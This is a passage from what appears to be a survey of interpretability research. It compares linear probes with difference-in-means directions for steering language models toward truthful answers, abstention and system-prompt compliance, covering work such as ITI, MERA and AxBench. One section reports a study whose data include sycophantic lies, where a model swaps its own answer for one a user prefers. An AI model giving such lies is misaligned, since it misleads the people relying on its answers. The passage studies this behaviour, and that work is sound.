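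This can make the probe's direction better or worse for steering, depending on how later layers use the two coordinates. If they respond to the sum, a push along the probe's direction has 78% of the effect of an equally long push along the difference in means. If they weight the coordinates as the best probe does, the push along the probe's direction has 28% more effect than the push along the difference in means. An experiment is needed to find out which direction changes answers more, because the geometry only explains why the two differ.

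### Converting a probe into a push

A probe's weights turn an activation into a score, while a steering direction is added to an activation to change it. The best probe is the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, so multiplying the probe by Σ recovers the difference in means as a steering direction. In the example, multiplying the weights 1 and 1/9 by the variances 1 and 9 gives the difference in means, (1, 1).

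In 2023, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a geometry that covers both reading and steering. An inner product is a rule for combining two vectors into a number, and it determines which vectors count as perpendicular. Their causal inner product makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), this unifies the geometry of probing and steering. The example shows how changing the inner product can do this. If the second coordinate counts for only a ninth as much as the first, the product of (1, 1) with an activation (h₁, h₂) is h₁ + h₂/9, which is the score that the best probe computes. One vector can then serve as both probe and push, which is generally not possible in the ordinary geometry that steering experiments use.

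Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe adding a probe's weights directly to an activation as a type mismatch. They study the final activation, which determines the probability of every next token. The model has a vector for each token, and the average of these vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is another description of the same activation. Their method, dual steering, adds the probe's weights to this average and then finds the activation that matches the result. They prove that this activation changes the model's predictions the least among all activations with the same probe score.

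Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 40%, "mother" 20% and "friend" 40%. A push from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" at 40%, but an ordinary push along a probe's weights may also raise "friend". Park and colleagues pushed verbs toward the third person in one test on Gemma-3-4B. The ordinary push temporarily moved much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it straight from "maintain" to "maintains". Dual steering applies directly only where an activation determines the output probabilities, whereas most truth interventions act in the middle layers.

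### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured reading and steering along a whole series of directions between the best probe and the difference in means. If δ is the difference in means, Σ the covariance within each group and I the identity matrix, each direction is

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ, rescaled to length 1

Adding λ to every coordinate's variance makes the differences between the variances matter less. In the example, λ = 0 gives the best probe, which is 39 degrees from the difference in means. Setting λ to 5, the average of the two variances, reduces the angle to 22 degrees, and setting it to 50 reduces the angle to 4 degrees. Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of the average variance, τ.

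They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at one layer slightly before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they computed the directions from true and false answers to half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested them on the other half. They measured how much steering changed the margin, which is the log probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and measured how much steering favoured positive words over negative ones after "Overall, the experience was".

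A direction could have a larger steering effect just because it disturbs the model more. The researchers therefore compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured by how much a push along each direction changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The table gives the steering effect of three directions as a share of the difference-in-means direction's effect.

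| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 74% | 100% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 80% | 112% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 107% | 103% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 121% | 129% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 142% | 151% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 127% | 116% |

Reading worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of .96 to .98. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the answer margin 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, so in all six cases the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. But for sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means.

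In Gemma, the difference-in-means direction read truth barely better than chance, with an AUROC of .596, but pushing the model's activations along it raised the answer margin by 0.56. This multiplies the ratio of the true answer's probability to the best false answer's by about 1.8. The effect was about the same in Qwen and smaller in Llama, where the ratio rose by a factor of 1.4. These shifts are modest and don't necessarily change which answer the model gives.

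Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether simple geometry explains the gap. If a push works only through its component along the difference in means, its effect should depend on its angle to that direction and on how strong it can be before its side effects reach the permitted limit. Directions near the best probes had a cosine similarity of .25 to .46 with the difference in means, and pushes along them could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as pushes along the difference in means. The predictions closely followed the rise and fall of the measured effects but were less reliable for individual values. For truthfulness at λ = τ, the predicted values were 38% for Llama and 33% for Gemma, while the measured values were 21% and 64%. In Gemma, the part of the push outside the difference in means evidently also contributes to the effect.

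### How stable the gap is

When the researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference in means than the best directions for reading in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where a push along the difference in means had almost no effect. The researchers compared the ranges of directions within one standard error of the best for each purpose. The 59 cases include some where the two ranges overlapped, but in 55 of them there was no overlap.

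Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided that an intermediate direction would count as steering better than the difference in means if it had at least 10% more effect on new examples, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction met this criterion in any of the three models, although Qwen came close with a gain of 9.6%. At some other layers, intermediate directions did meet it. The results therefore support steering near the difference in means, but they don't show that it is exactly the best choice.

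The apparent success of sentiment probes at steering depended largely on the texts used. Intermediate directions initially passed the test in all three models, with gains of 27% to 56%, but the researchers had computed these directions from longer passages of the reviews than they used as steering prompts. When they used the same texts for both, the gain vanished in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The steering effect at λ = τ also fell, from 76–100% of the effect of the difference in means to 22–54%.

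The truthfulness results also depended on the main steering prompt, which began by telling the model to answer literally and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. Without this instruction, the effect of steering Gemma with the difference in means fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The direction at λ = τ, one of the best probes, then had a 30% larger effect than the difference in means. Another direction, closer to the difference in means, steered even better, but reusing the probe would have been the better of the two standard choices.

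These experiments tested directions calculated from a formula, not logistic regression probes trained in the usual way. The truth directions were calculated and tested on questions from a single benchmark, so the results don't show that the same directions would steer answers to other kinds of question.

### Evidence from other concepts

A broader comparison suggests that the gap is not specific to truth. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, every method had to detect it in a text and steer the model to include it in a reply. Another language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. For each method and concept, the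 researchers chose the steering strength that scored best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | .942 | .239 |
| Linear probe | .940 | .098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | .695 | .165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | .917 | .157 |
| ReFT-r1 | .938 | .543 |
| Prompting | .929 | .894 |

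Difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but difference in means scored more than twice as high for steering. With sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into thousands of component features, choosing the feature that best detected each concept raised the detection AUROC from .695 to .917 but slightly lowered the steering score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders and argues that they can outperform simple baselines. This does not affect the comparison between difference in means and the linear probe.

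ReFT-r1 shows that a single direction can do reasonably well at both detecting a concept and making the model write text containing it. Wu and colleagues trained it to do both. It still did much worse at the second task than asking the model to include the concept. Getting a model to mention a concept such as a bridge is also quite different from getting it to prefer true answers, so the scores don't show how well any of these methods would steer truthfulness.

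### When an average of probes steers well

Probe directions can sometimes steer a model strongly. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied what Llama-3.1-8B does when the developer's system prompt and the user give incompatible instructions. The model usually obeyed the user. The researchers looked for directions that separate the model's activations just before it obeys the system prompt from those just before it obeys the user, then pushed the activations toward the system prompt side.

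They tested four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the opening word. They trained a logistic regression probe at layer 12 for each conflict, then averaged the four probes' directions. Pushing along this average direction raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. At a somewhat lower strength, the average direction reached 39.5%, while the individual probes' directions reached only 11% to 26%.

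The direction that separated the two outcomes best at that layer did much worse, reaching only 15.6% and causing refusals and repetition. It was the difference in means multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix, the kind of probe that Sadeghi and Becker's formula approaches when λ is small. The plain difference in means read the outcome less accurately. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't report steering with it, so their result doesn't contradict the advantage of difference in means. It shows that suitable combinations of probes can steer well, and that the most accurate probe may steer badly.

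Averaging may help by reducing what is specific to each conflict. Suppose each probe's direction is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a specific part of length 2, and that all these parts are perpendicular. The cosine similarity between one probe's direction and the shared part is then 1/√5, or .45. Averaging four probes halves the length of the specific part to 1 and raises the similarity to 1/√2, or .71. The experiment didn't test this explanation. The benefit was also uneven, as six of the eight combinations of conflict and assigned instruction exceeded 65%, while two barely changed.

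The study also shows that steering scores can be misleading. With one probe trained on all the conflicts together, 27.6% of replies appeared to follow the system prompt, but 98.3% of the model's output consisted of repetition loops. In another case, the model had to write in the present tense but avoided the past tense by switching to the future, and the automatic check counted this as a success. The researchers excluded incoherent replies from their main results, but a fluent reply in the wrong tense could still pass.

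### Carrying directions from one model to another

Probes and steering directions must also be transferred between models differently. Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 neutral texts to fit linear maps between the activations of their three models. A steering direction d from model A is a displacement, so it is multiplied by M, the matrix that maps A's activations to B's, which gives Md. To use A's probe w on model B, researchers map B's activations back to A with a second matrix, N, and apply w there. This is equivalent to applying the probe Nᵀw directly to B's activations, where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns exchanged.

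Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if the model's own probe has an AUROC of .96 and the transferred probe has .89, the transferred probe keeps .39/.46, or 85%, since chance is .5. The transferred difference in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own difference in means. It kept a smaller share than the probe did in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered six ordered pairs of models and two concepts.

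This is only modest evidence that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. Near its maximum, AUROC falls little even when a probe separates the groups much less clearly. When the researchers measured that separation directly, the probes kept 65% to 79% of it and still had an advantage over steering in 9 of 12 comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set beforehand. The maps also fitted texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral ones, which may explain part of the loss in steering.

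Using the wrong transfer rule had a much clearer effect. Probes transferred into Gemma as if they were displacements kept at most 17% of their above-chance performance. Gemma's difference in means kept 62% to 81% of its steering effect in the other models when treated as a displacement, but almost none when treated as a probe.

### Steering toward "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker then tried to make the models reply "I don't know" to questions they could not answer correctly. They used 4,000 questions from PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions about both famous and obscure subjects. For each question, each model gave its most likely answer and five randomly sampled answers, and could reply "I don't know". They computed a direction from the activations just before the answer by comparing questions where none of the six answers was correct with those where at least one was.

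When none of the six sampled answers was correct, they called a wrong answer uncertain if it appeared at most twice and confident if it appeared at least four times. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of "I don't know" replies at the same side effect.

| Questions | Direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | Difference in means | +44 | +30 | +18 |
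| Uncertain errors | Probe | +32 | +28 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors | Random | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | Difference in means | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | Difference in means | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The push made the models withdraw many uncertain errors but few confident ones. It rarely produced a correct answer, even when one had appeared among the model's sampled answers. In those cases, 11% of wrong answers became correct in Llama and 3% in each of the other models, while a random push corrected 6% to 9%. These figures are imprecise because each model had only 33 to 71 such questions, but they give no evidence that the push helps a model retrieve a fact.

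The direction may represent a readiness to decline rather than ignorance itself. For 68% to 92% of the questions without a correct answer, the model had already replied "I don't know", so the difference in means mostly separates those replies from correct answers. The probe and the difference in means had nearly the same effect in Qwen and Gemma, so the large gap between them for truthfulness doesn't extend to every related concept.

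The probe was also useful for deciding which questions to steer. In Llama, steering only the questions the probe flagged reduced the loss of correct answers from 7.5 to 2.5 percentage points and kept 65% of the gain in abstention on uncertain errors. This selective steering increased abstention on those errors by 29 points, compared with 25 points for a weaker push on every question with the same loss of correct answers. The increases were 25 and 12 points in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma. A probe is not always needed to select questions, though. In Llama, selecting them by the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer kept 90% of the gain with less than half the loss of correct answers.

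### When to reuse a probe direction

A probe direction is safe to reuse for changing answers when it is nearly parallel to the difference in means. This happens when activations with the same label vary about equally in every direction, because dividing the difference in means by equal variances changes only its length. A heavy penalty on large weights also turns a logistic regression probe toward the difference in means, but usually makes the probe less accurate. Researchers can check the cosine similarity between the probe direction and the difference in means, or multiply the probe's weights by the covariance matrix to convert them to the difference-in-means direction.

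If the directions differ, a probe's high AUROC is no reason to expect it to steer well. Researchers should compare the probe with the difference in means and with random directions, matching the size of the side effects and using the prompts they plan to steer. Gemma's results without the opening instruction show that the probe may occasionally steer best. Researchers can use the best probe as it is to detect false statements or choose when to intervene.

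The gap also weakens some earlier negative results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found that small pushes along an accurate probe's direction never restored truthful answers. This could mean that the model's answers no longer depended on its representation of truth, or that the probe's direction was a poor choice for changing answers. Repeating the test with the difference-in-means direction would help distinguish the two explanations.

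## How much do truth directions change answers to open factual questions?

To answer an open question, a model has to produce the fact itself, whereas to judge a statement it only has to choose between two labels for a claim supplied in the prompt. Steering usually adds the same vector whatever the question, so the vector can't supply the name or date needed to answer a particular question. At best, it can make later layers favour true answers over false ones that also have high probability. In experiments so far, steering has improved answers slightly or not at all, but it has a much larger effect on whether the model answers.

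### One general direction and many specific ones

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues tested whether models represent truth in general or each kind of truth separately. They used true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also collected sycophantic lies, in which the model replaced its own answer with one that a supposedly expert user preferred.

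In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but it barely detected sycophantic lies (an AUROC of about .55). A probe trained on all the data worked on everything, so a general truth direction exists, even though training on one kind of truth doesn't find it.

To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues extended INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. They first trained probes on all kinds of data together, which produced a series of perpendicular directions that each worked on every kind. They removed these directions, then removed directions that only some kinds shared, and finally trained new probes on one kind of data at a time. Most of the directions these new probes found were accurate on their own kind of data and close to chance on the rest.

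Other directions fall between these extremes. After LEACE erased one kind of truth, probes trained on another kind still worked perfectly on their own data, but now transferred to only some of the remaining kinds.

### A 5% change in the odds

The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions with checked answers. They paired each correct answer with a distractor, an answer of the same type from another question, such as one person's name with another's. They measured how much steering changed the gap

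log P(correct answer) − log P(distractor)

They multiplied each direction by −2 and added the result to the output of layer 15's feed-forward network. The table shows the average change for 14 specific directions and for the general one.

| Direction | Change in the gap | Change in the odds | Change in the gap, most confident tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific (average) | +0.05 | +5% | +0.10 |
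| General | −0.07 | −7% | −0.11 |

A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds by e^0.05, or about 1.05. If the correct answer was three times as probable as the distractor before steering, it would be 3.15 times as probable afterwards. If these were the only two possible answers, the probability of the correct one would rise from 75% to 75.9%. Sadeghi and Becker raised a similar margin by 0.56 in Gemma, though they used different questions and set the steering strength differently.

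Steering reinforced correct preferences, and its effect grew with the model's initial confidence in the correct answer. In the tenth of questions where that confidence was lowest, the model favoured the distractor, and steering did almost nothing to change this.

Even a larger gap might not have improved the model's answers. The distractor belongs to an unrelated question, so the model can rate the correct name as more likely than the distractor and still answer with a third name. The specific directions that worked also mainly made the distractor less likely and left the probability of the correct answer about the same. Making the distractor less likely doesn't improve the answer if the model would never have written it.

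The paper reports no random directions for comparison, so it's unclear how much of a 0.05 change would come from any push of that size. It also doesn't state which way the truth directions point, which matters because the strength is negative. If they point toward falsehood, multiplying by −2 gives a push toward truth, and the specific directions help. The researchers assume this in their interpretation, and it fits the sycophancy data, where they describe lies as the positive examples. In the other data, however, "positive" seems to mean true.

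If the directions point toward truth, the improvement came from pushing toward falsehood. Reversing a small push roughly reverses its effect, so pushing toward truth would then hurt along the specific directions and help along the general one. The researchers could settle this by stating which label their probes score higher and repeating the test at +2.

### Why the general direction may have failed

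Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions are useful for monitoring a model, but that controlling its answers seems to require specific ones. They suggest that a general direction may just be a combination of specific directions that happens to be good for detecting truth, and that only the specific directions affect the model's output.

They also offer a simpler explanation. The general direction had to cover sycophancy as well as facts, whereas SimpleQA only tests facts. Steering along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than steering along the general one. The two concepts also seem to be further apart in chat models than in base models, which would make a single direction for both a compromise. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of .74 in the base versions of Llama's 8B and 70B models, but only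 .59 and .62 in the chat versions.

The sycophancy explanation is more plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers removed the general directions before they looked for specific ones, which makes the two sets perpendicular. The general direction therefore can't be a combination of the specific directions they tested, and it doesn't contain the sycophancy direction they tested. This means the harm from that sycophancy direction doesn't explain the harm from the general one. A better test would train a general direction on every kind of data except sycophancy. If steering along it improved the answers, generality itself would not be the problem.

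All the directions also came from logistic regression probes, which often steer worse than differences in means, so the experiment may underestimate how well both general and specific truth directions can steer.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

A small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat with difference-in-means vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the sets were about a model's character or goals, and one was TruthfulQA. For each question, they tried seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the model's preference for the intended answer. They call a question anti-steerable if the slope is negative, which means that steering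 has the opposite of the intended effect. In several sets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

Part of the variation came from the form of the answer. Some directions worked better when the intended answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or option A rather than B. Suppose a push raises the score of the intended answer by 1, but also raises "Yes" by 2 relative to "No". The net effect is +3 when the intended answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No". If the questions are split evenly between the two answers, the average effect is +1, which looks like a success even though the push works against the intended answer on half the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answers when they computed the directions, but this did not remove the bias. In many sets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

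*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the directions in the 2024 study transferred best to new prompts when the model already showed the target behaviour without steering. This resembles the SimpleQA result, where steering mostly strengthened preferences that were already correct.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 1,273 multiple-choice medical exam questions, for which the model wrote out its reasoning. Liu focused on errors on questions the model got right in at least 60% of attempts, so it clearly had some ability to answer them. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts raised the model's overall accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

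Liu tried steering with differences in means, probe directions and combinations of several directions or layers, but none of the 29 configurations reliably improved accuracy. Directions matched to the type of error lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while a general direction toward correct answers, shared across error types, lowered it by 12.1 points. The general direction in the SimpleQA experiment also did more harm than the specific ones. But Liu's general direction came from differences in means, so reusing a probe's direction can't be the reason it failed.

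In the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, 38% to 56% of the answers changed, even though accuracy did not. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the model sampled its answers with a little randomness. But with two of the methods, steering spoiled two to 3.6 times as many answers as it corrected, and the model's choices shifted toward one of the options. For individual questions, the probe's score did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

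The main probe was only 72% accurate at recognizing the errors Liu was interested in, while always guessing the more common label would have been 67% accurate. Another probe distinguished these errors from correct answers with 82% accuracy, but steering with it raised the model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. A correctness probe did help to decide which answers to trust. When Liu kept only the 60% of answers that it scored highest, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

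### Setting the strength for each token

If inputs respond differently, using the same strength for all of them will push some too far and others not far enough. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, developed a method called MERA that adjusts the strength to each token and layer. They train a linear probe w to predict the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives the correct label. They then look for the smallest push v that brings the predicted error w·h down to a threshold α. The solution is

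v = [(α − w·h) / (w·w)] w if w·h > α, and v = 0 otherwise

Suppose w is (0.1, 0.2) and the activation h is (3, 2), so the predicted error is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.4, the fraction is −0.3/0.05 = −6, and the push is (−0.6, −1.2). This moves the activation to (2.4, 0.8), where the predicted error is 0.4. An activation with a predicted error of 0.3 would not change.

The formula reduces the predicted error, which doesn't guarantee that the model will make fewer mistakes. Hedström and colleagues therefore test several thresholds on separate labeled examples. They accept a threshold only if it improves accuracy by more than

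√(log(2K/δ) / 2N)

where K is the number of thresholds, N the number of examples and δ the accepted risk of error. With 10 thresholds, 500 examples and a risk of 1%, accuracy has to improve by more than 8.7 percentage points. If no threshold passes, the method abstains, which here means that it leaves the model unsteered, not that the model declines to answer.

The researchers tested MERA on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Its score is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that it closed, so improving from 60% to 80% scores +.50. Scores reached +.87 for recognizing spam and +.53 for yes/no questions. On two sets of school and professional exam questions from MMLU, however, 19 of the 24 scores were zero, three were gains of .10 to .33, and two were losses of .01. MERA's caution prevented most of the damage that fixed strengths caused, but it rarely improved answers to the questions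 that depend most on knowledge.

Steering Qwen2.5-3B along one difference-in-means direction lowered performance on the school questions at a fixed strength (−.09 and −.12 under two ways of reading the model's answer) but raised it when MERA adjusted the strength (+.21 and +.13). Some steering failures may therefore come from the strength rather than the direction.

The large gains on spam and yes/no questions are weaker evidence about truth because the researchers trained a separate probe for each task, and because steering with only two labels can raise accuracy by correcting a bias toward one of them. They also didn't test free-form answers. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) notes that MERA was mainly designed for tasks with labeled answers, and that its evaluation doesn't measure whether steered text still reads plausibly.

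Later researchers have compared MERA with other ways of adjusting steering strength, though not on factual questions. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), MERA made a fixed-strength method better at reducing toxic language while preserving general knowledge, but in most settings it did worse than the paper's own method of adjustment.

### Steering the decision to answer

Steering changes a model's willingness to answer much more than it changes the answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They converted SimpleQA questions to multiple choice with four options and measured each model's confidence in its chosen answer. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option for declining to answer, and told the model to use it if no answer was clearly correct.

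In GPT-4o, confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B and in larger models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma on 500 questions. They computed the steering direction as the difference in means between 25 questions the model had answered with high confidence and 25 it had answered with low confidence. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the results of the strongest pushes, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracy on answered questions, which was 59.2% after the push toward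 low confidence and 53.7% after the push toward high confidence.

| Push | Abstained | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward low confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
| Toward high confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% |

Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Moving from the strongest push toward low confidence to the strongest push toward high confidence raised the share of correct answers by 30 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 29 points. The model answered more often, but only about half of the additional answers were right.

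Pushing in opposite directions had opposite effects on abstention, so general disturbance can't explain the result. But the direction may represent a readiness to abstain rather than confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining.

They estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in how the model uses confidence to decide. But they calculated the shift from the probabilities of the options the model was choosing between, and the model always chose the most probable one. A shift in confidence measured this way is almost the same as a change in the decision, so the estimate doesn't show that confidence changes first.

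The activations that the researchers steered also contained little information about whether an answer was correct. A probe on them had an AUROC of .59. After accounting for the model's confidence, the rest of this signal predicted abstention no better than chance (.51). The model seems to decide whether to abstain based on how confident it is, without any separate knowledge of whether it is right.

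Steering a model to abstain can work more consistently across inputs than trying to correct its answers. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) measured how a previously published steering method changed a model's replies to 400 questions about entities such as songs and movies. Abstentions rose from 132 to 316. With steering, the model declined 197 (74%) of the 268 questions it had answered before, and answered 13 (10%) of the 132 it had declined. Some inputs therefore moved the wrong way, but a far smaller share than in the worst sets of the 2024 study, where nearly half did.

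## How does inference-time intervention raise truthfulness scores?

The modest effects on open questions contrast with the best-known result in this field. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) pushed the outputs of a few dozen attention heads along truth directions while the model generated text. This doubled the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They wanted to close the gap between LLaMA-7B's own answers on TruthfulQA and probes on its activations, which were about 40 percentage points more accurate.

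### The algorithm

Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention (ITI) using TruthfulQA itself. The benchmark has several true and false answers to each question, for a total of 5,918 labeled question-answer pairs. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Run the model on the pairs and record the output of every attention head at the last token of the answer. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and each one's output is a vector of 128 numbers.
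2. Train a separate linear probe on each head to predict whether the answer is true, using four fifths of the pairs, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes and leave the others alone.
4. For each chosen head, compute the difference in means between true and false answers and rescale it to length 1. Call this direction θ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
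5. While the model writes, replace the output x of each chosen head with x + ασθ at every new token. The strength α is the same for all heads.

Multiplying by σ gives a larger push to heads whose outputs vary more along their direction. If σ is 0.2 for one head and 0.5 for another, a strength of 15 shifts the first head's output by 3 and the second's by 7.5.

The most accurate probe, on a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time, while probes on many other heads did no better than chance. After trying various settings, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15, which shifts each head's output by 15 standard deviations. Ordinary outputs rarely lie more than three or four standard deviations from their average, so a shift this large may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The intervention changes fewer than 5% of the heads, which limits its effect on the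 rest of the model.

Within each layer, the pushes add up to a single vector that stays the same regardless of the question or what the model has written so far. Li and colleagues note that this vector can be stored in the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. ITI therefore takes almost no extra computation.

### True answers and informative answers

In the main test, the model writes an answer to each question, and two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judge whether the answer is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by declining every question.

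The table gives scores in percent before and after ITI. Vicuna is another fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. The researchers computed the directions on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

| Model | True × informative | True | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

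Alpaca's combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, which the paper's abstract describes as a gain in truthfulness. The share of true answers rose slightly more, from 32.7% to 66.6%. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers gives the share of informative answers, which fell from 99% to 98% in Alpaca and from 93% to 84% in Vicuna.

With the intervention, Alpaca wrote twice as many true answers, but its MC1 score, the share of questions on which it ranked the true option first, rose by only four percentage points. The intervention evidently changed what the model wrote far more than how it ranked the benchmark's own answers, and whether such gains reflect truth is a separate question.

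Increasing the intervention strength, α, makes answers more truthful but less informative. As α grew, LLaMA-7B replied "I have no comment" more often, and its combined score rose to a peak and then fell. Li and colleagues leave the choice of α to users, since those who are very worried about false statements may accept more empty replies. The method needs little data. The share of true answers soon stopped rising as the researchers added training questions, and about 40 questions were enough to find useful heads and directions.

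### Which direction worked best

Li and colleagues also compared different directions in LLaMA-7B, choosing the best intervention strength for each. One came from contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without truth labels. KL divergence measures how much pushing along each direction changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

| Direction | Strength α | True × informative | True | KL divergence |
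|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

Pushing along the difference in means raised the combined score by 11.8 points, while pushing along the probe's weights raised it by 4.3. Later experiments ranked the two directions the same way. Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect, so the gain doesn't come from just any change to these heads. However, the random push also disturbed the model far less at the same nominal strength, so a random push strong enough to produce a KL divergence of 0.27 would have been a stricter control.

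Restricting the push to a few heads also helped. Pushing all heads gave a combined score of only 35.4%, even at the best strength. Picking individual coordinates from any head instead raised the share of true answers to 55.3%, but the combined score reached only 39.2% and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Transfer to other questions

Li and colleagues tested whether the directions work beyond TruthfulQA by applying them unchanged to three other benchmarks. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries, and TriviaQA of questions written by trivia enthusiasts. For both, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question, and the researchers counted how often LLaMA-7B gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on the general knowledge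 test MMLU.

These gains are small. On Natural Questions, the model only moved from slightly below to slightly above 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers. Still, ITI did not harm performance on any of the three. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat larger effects in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, where ITI raised the probability share of the true answers from 49.5% to 56.5% on Natural Questions and from 61.2% to 66.5% on TriviaQA. Both tests supplied the candidate answers, so neither shows that ITI helps a model produce the right name or date itself.

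### Steering only when an answer goes wrong

An intervention of constant strength affects right answers as well as wrong ones, and it can make a model evasive on questions it would have answered well. Many later methods therefore vary the strength. Like MERA, Cheng and colleagues' method uses probes to set the strength, but it intervenes only after detecting signs of an error in what the model has written.

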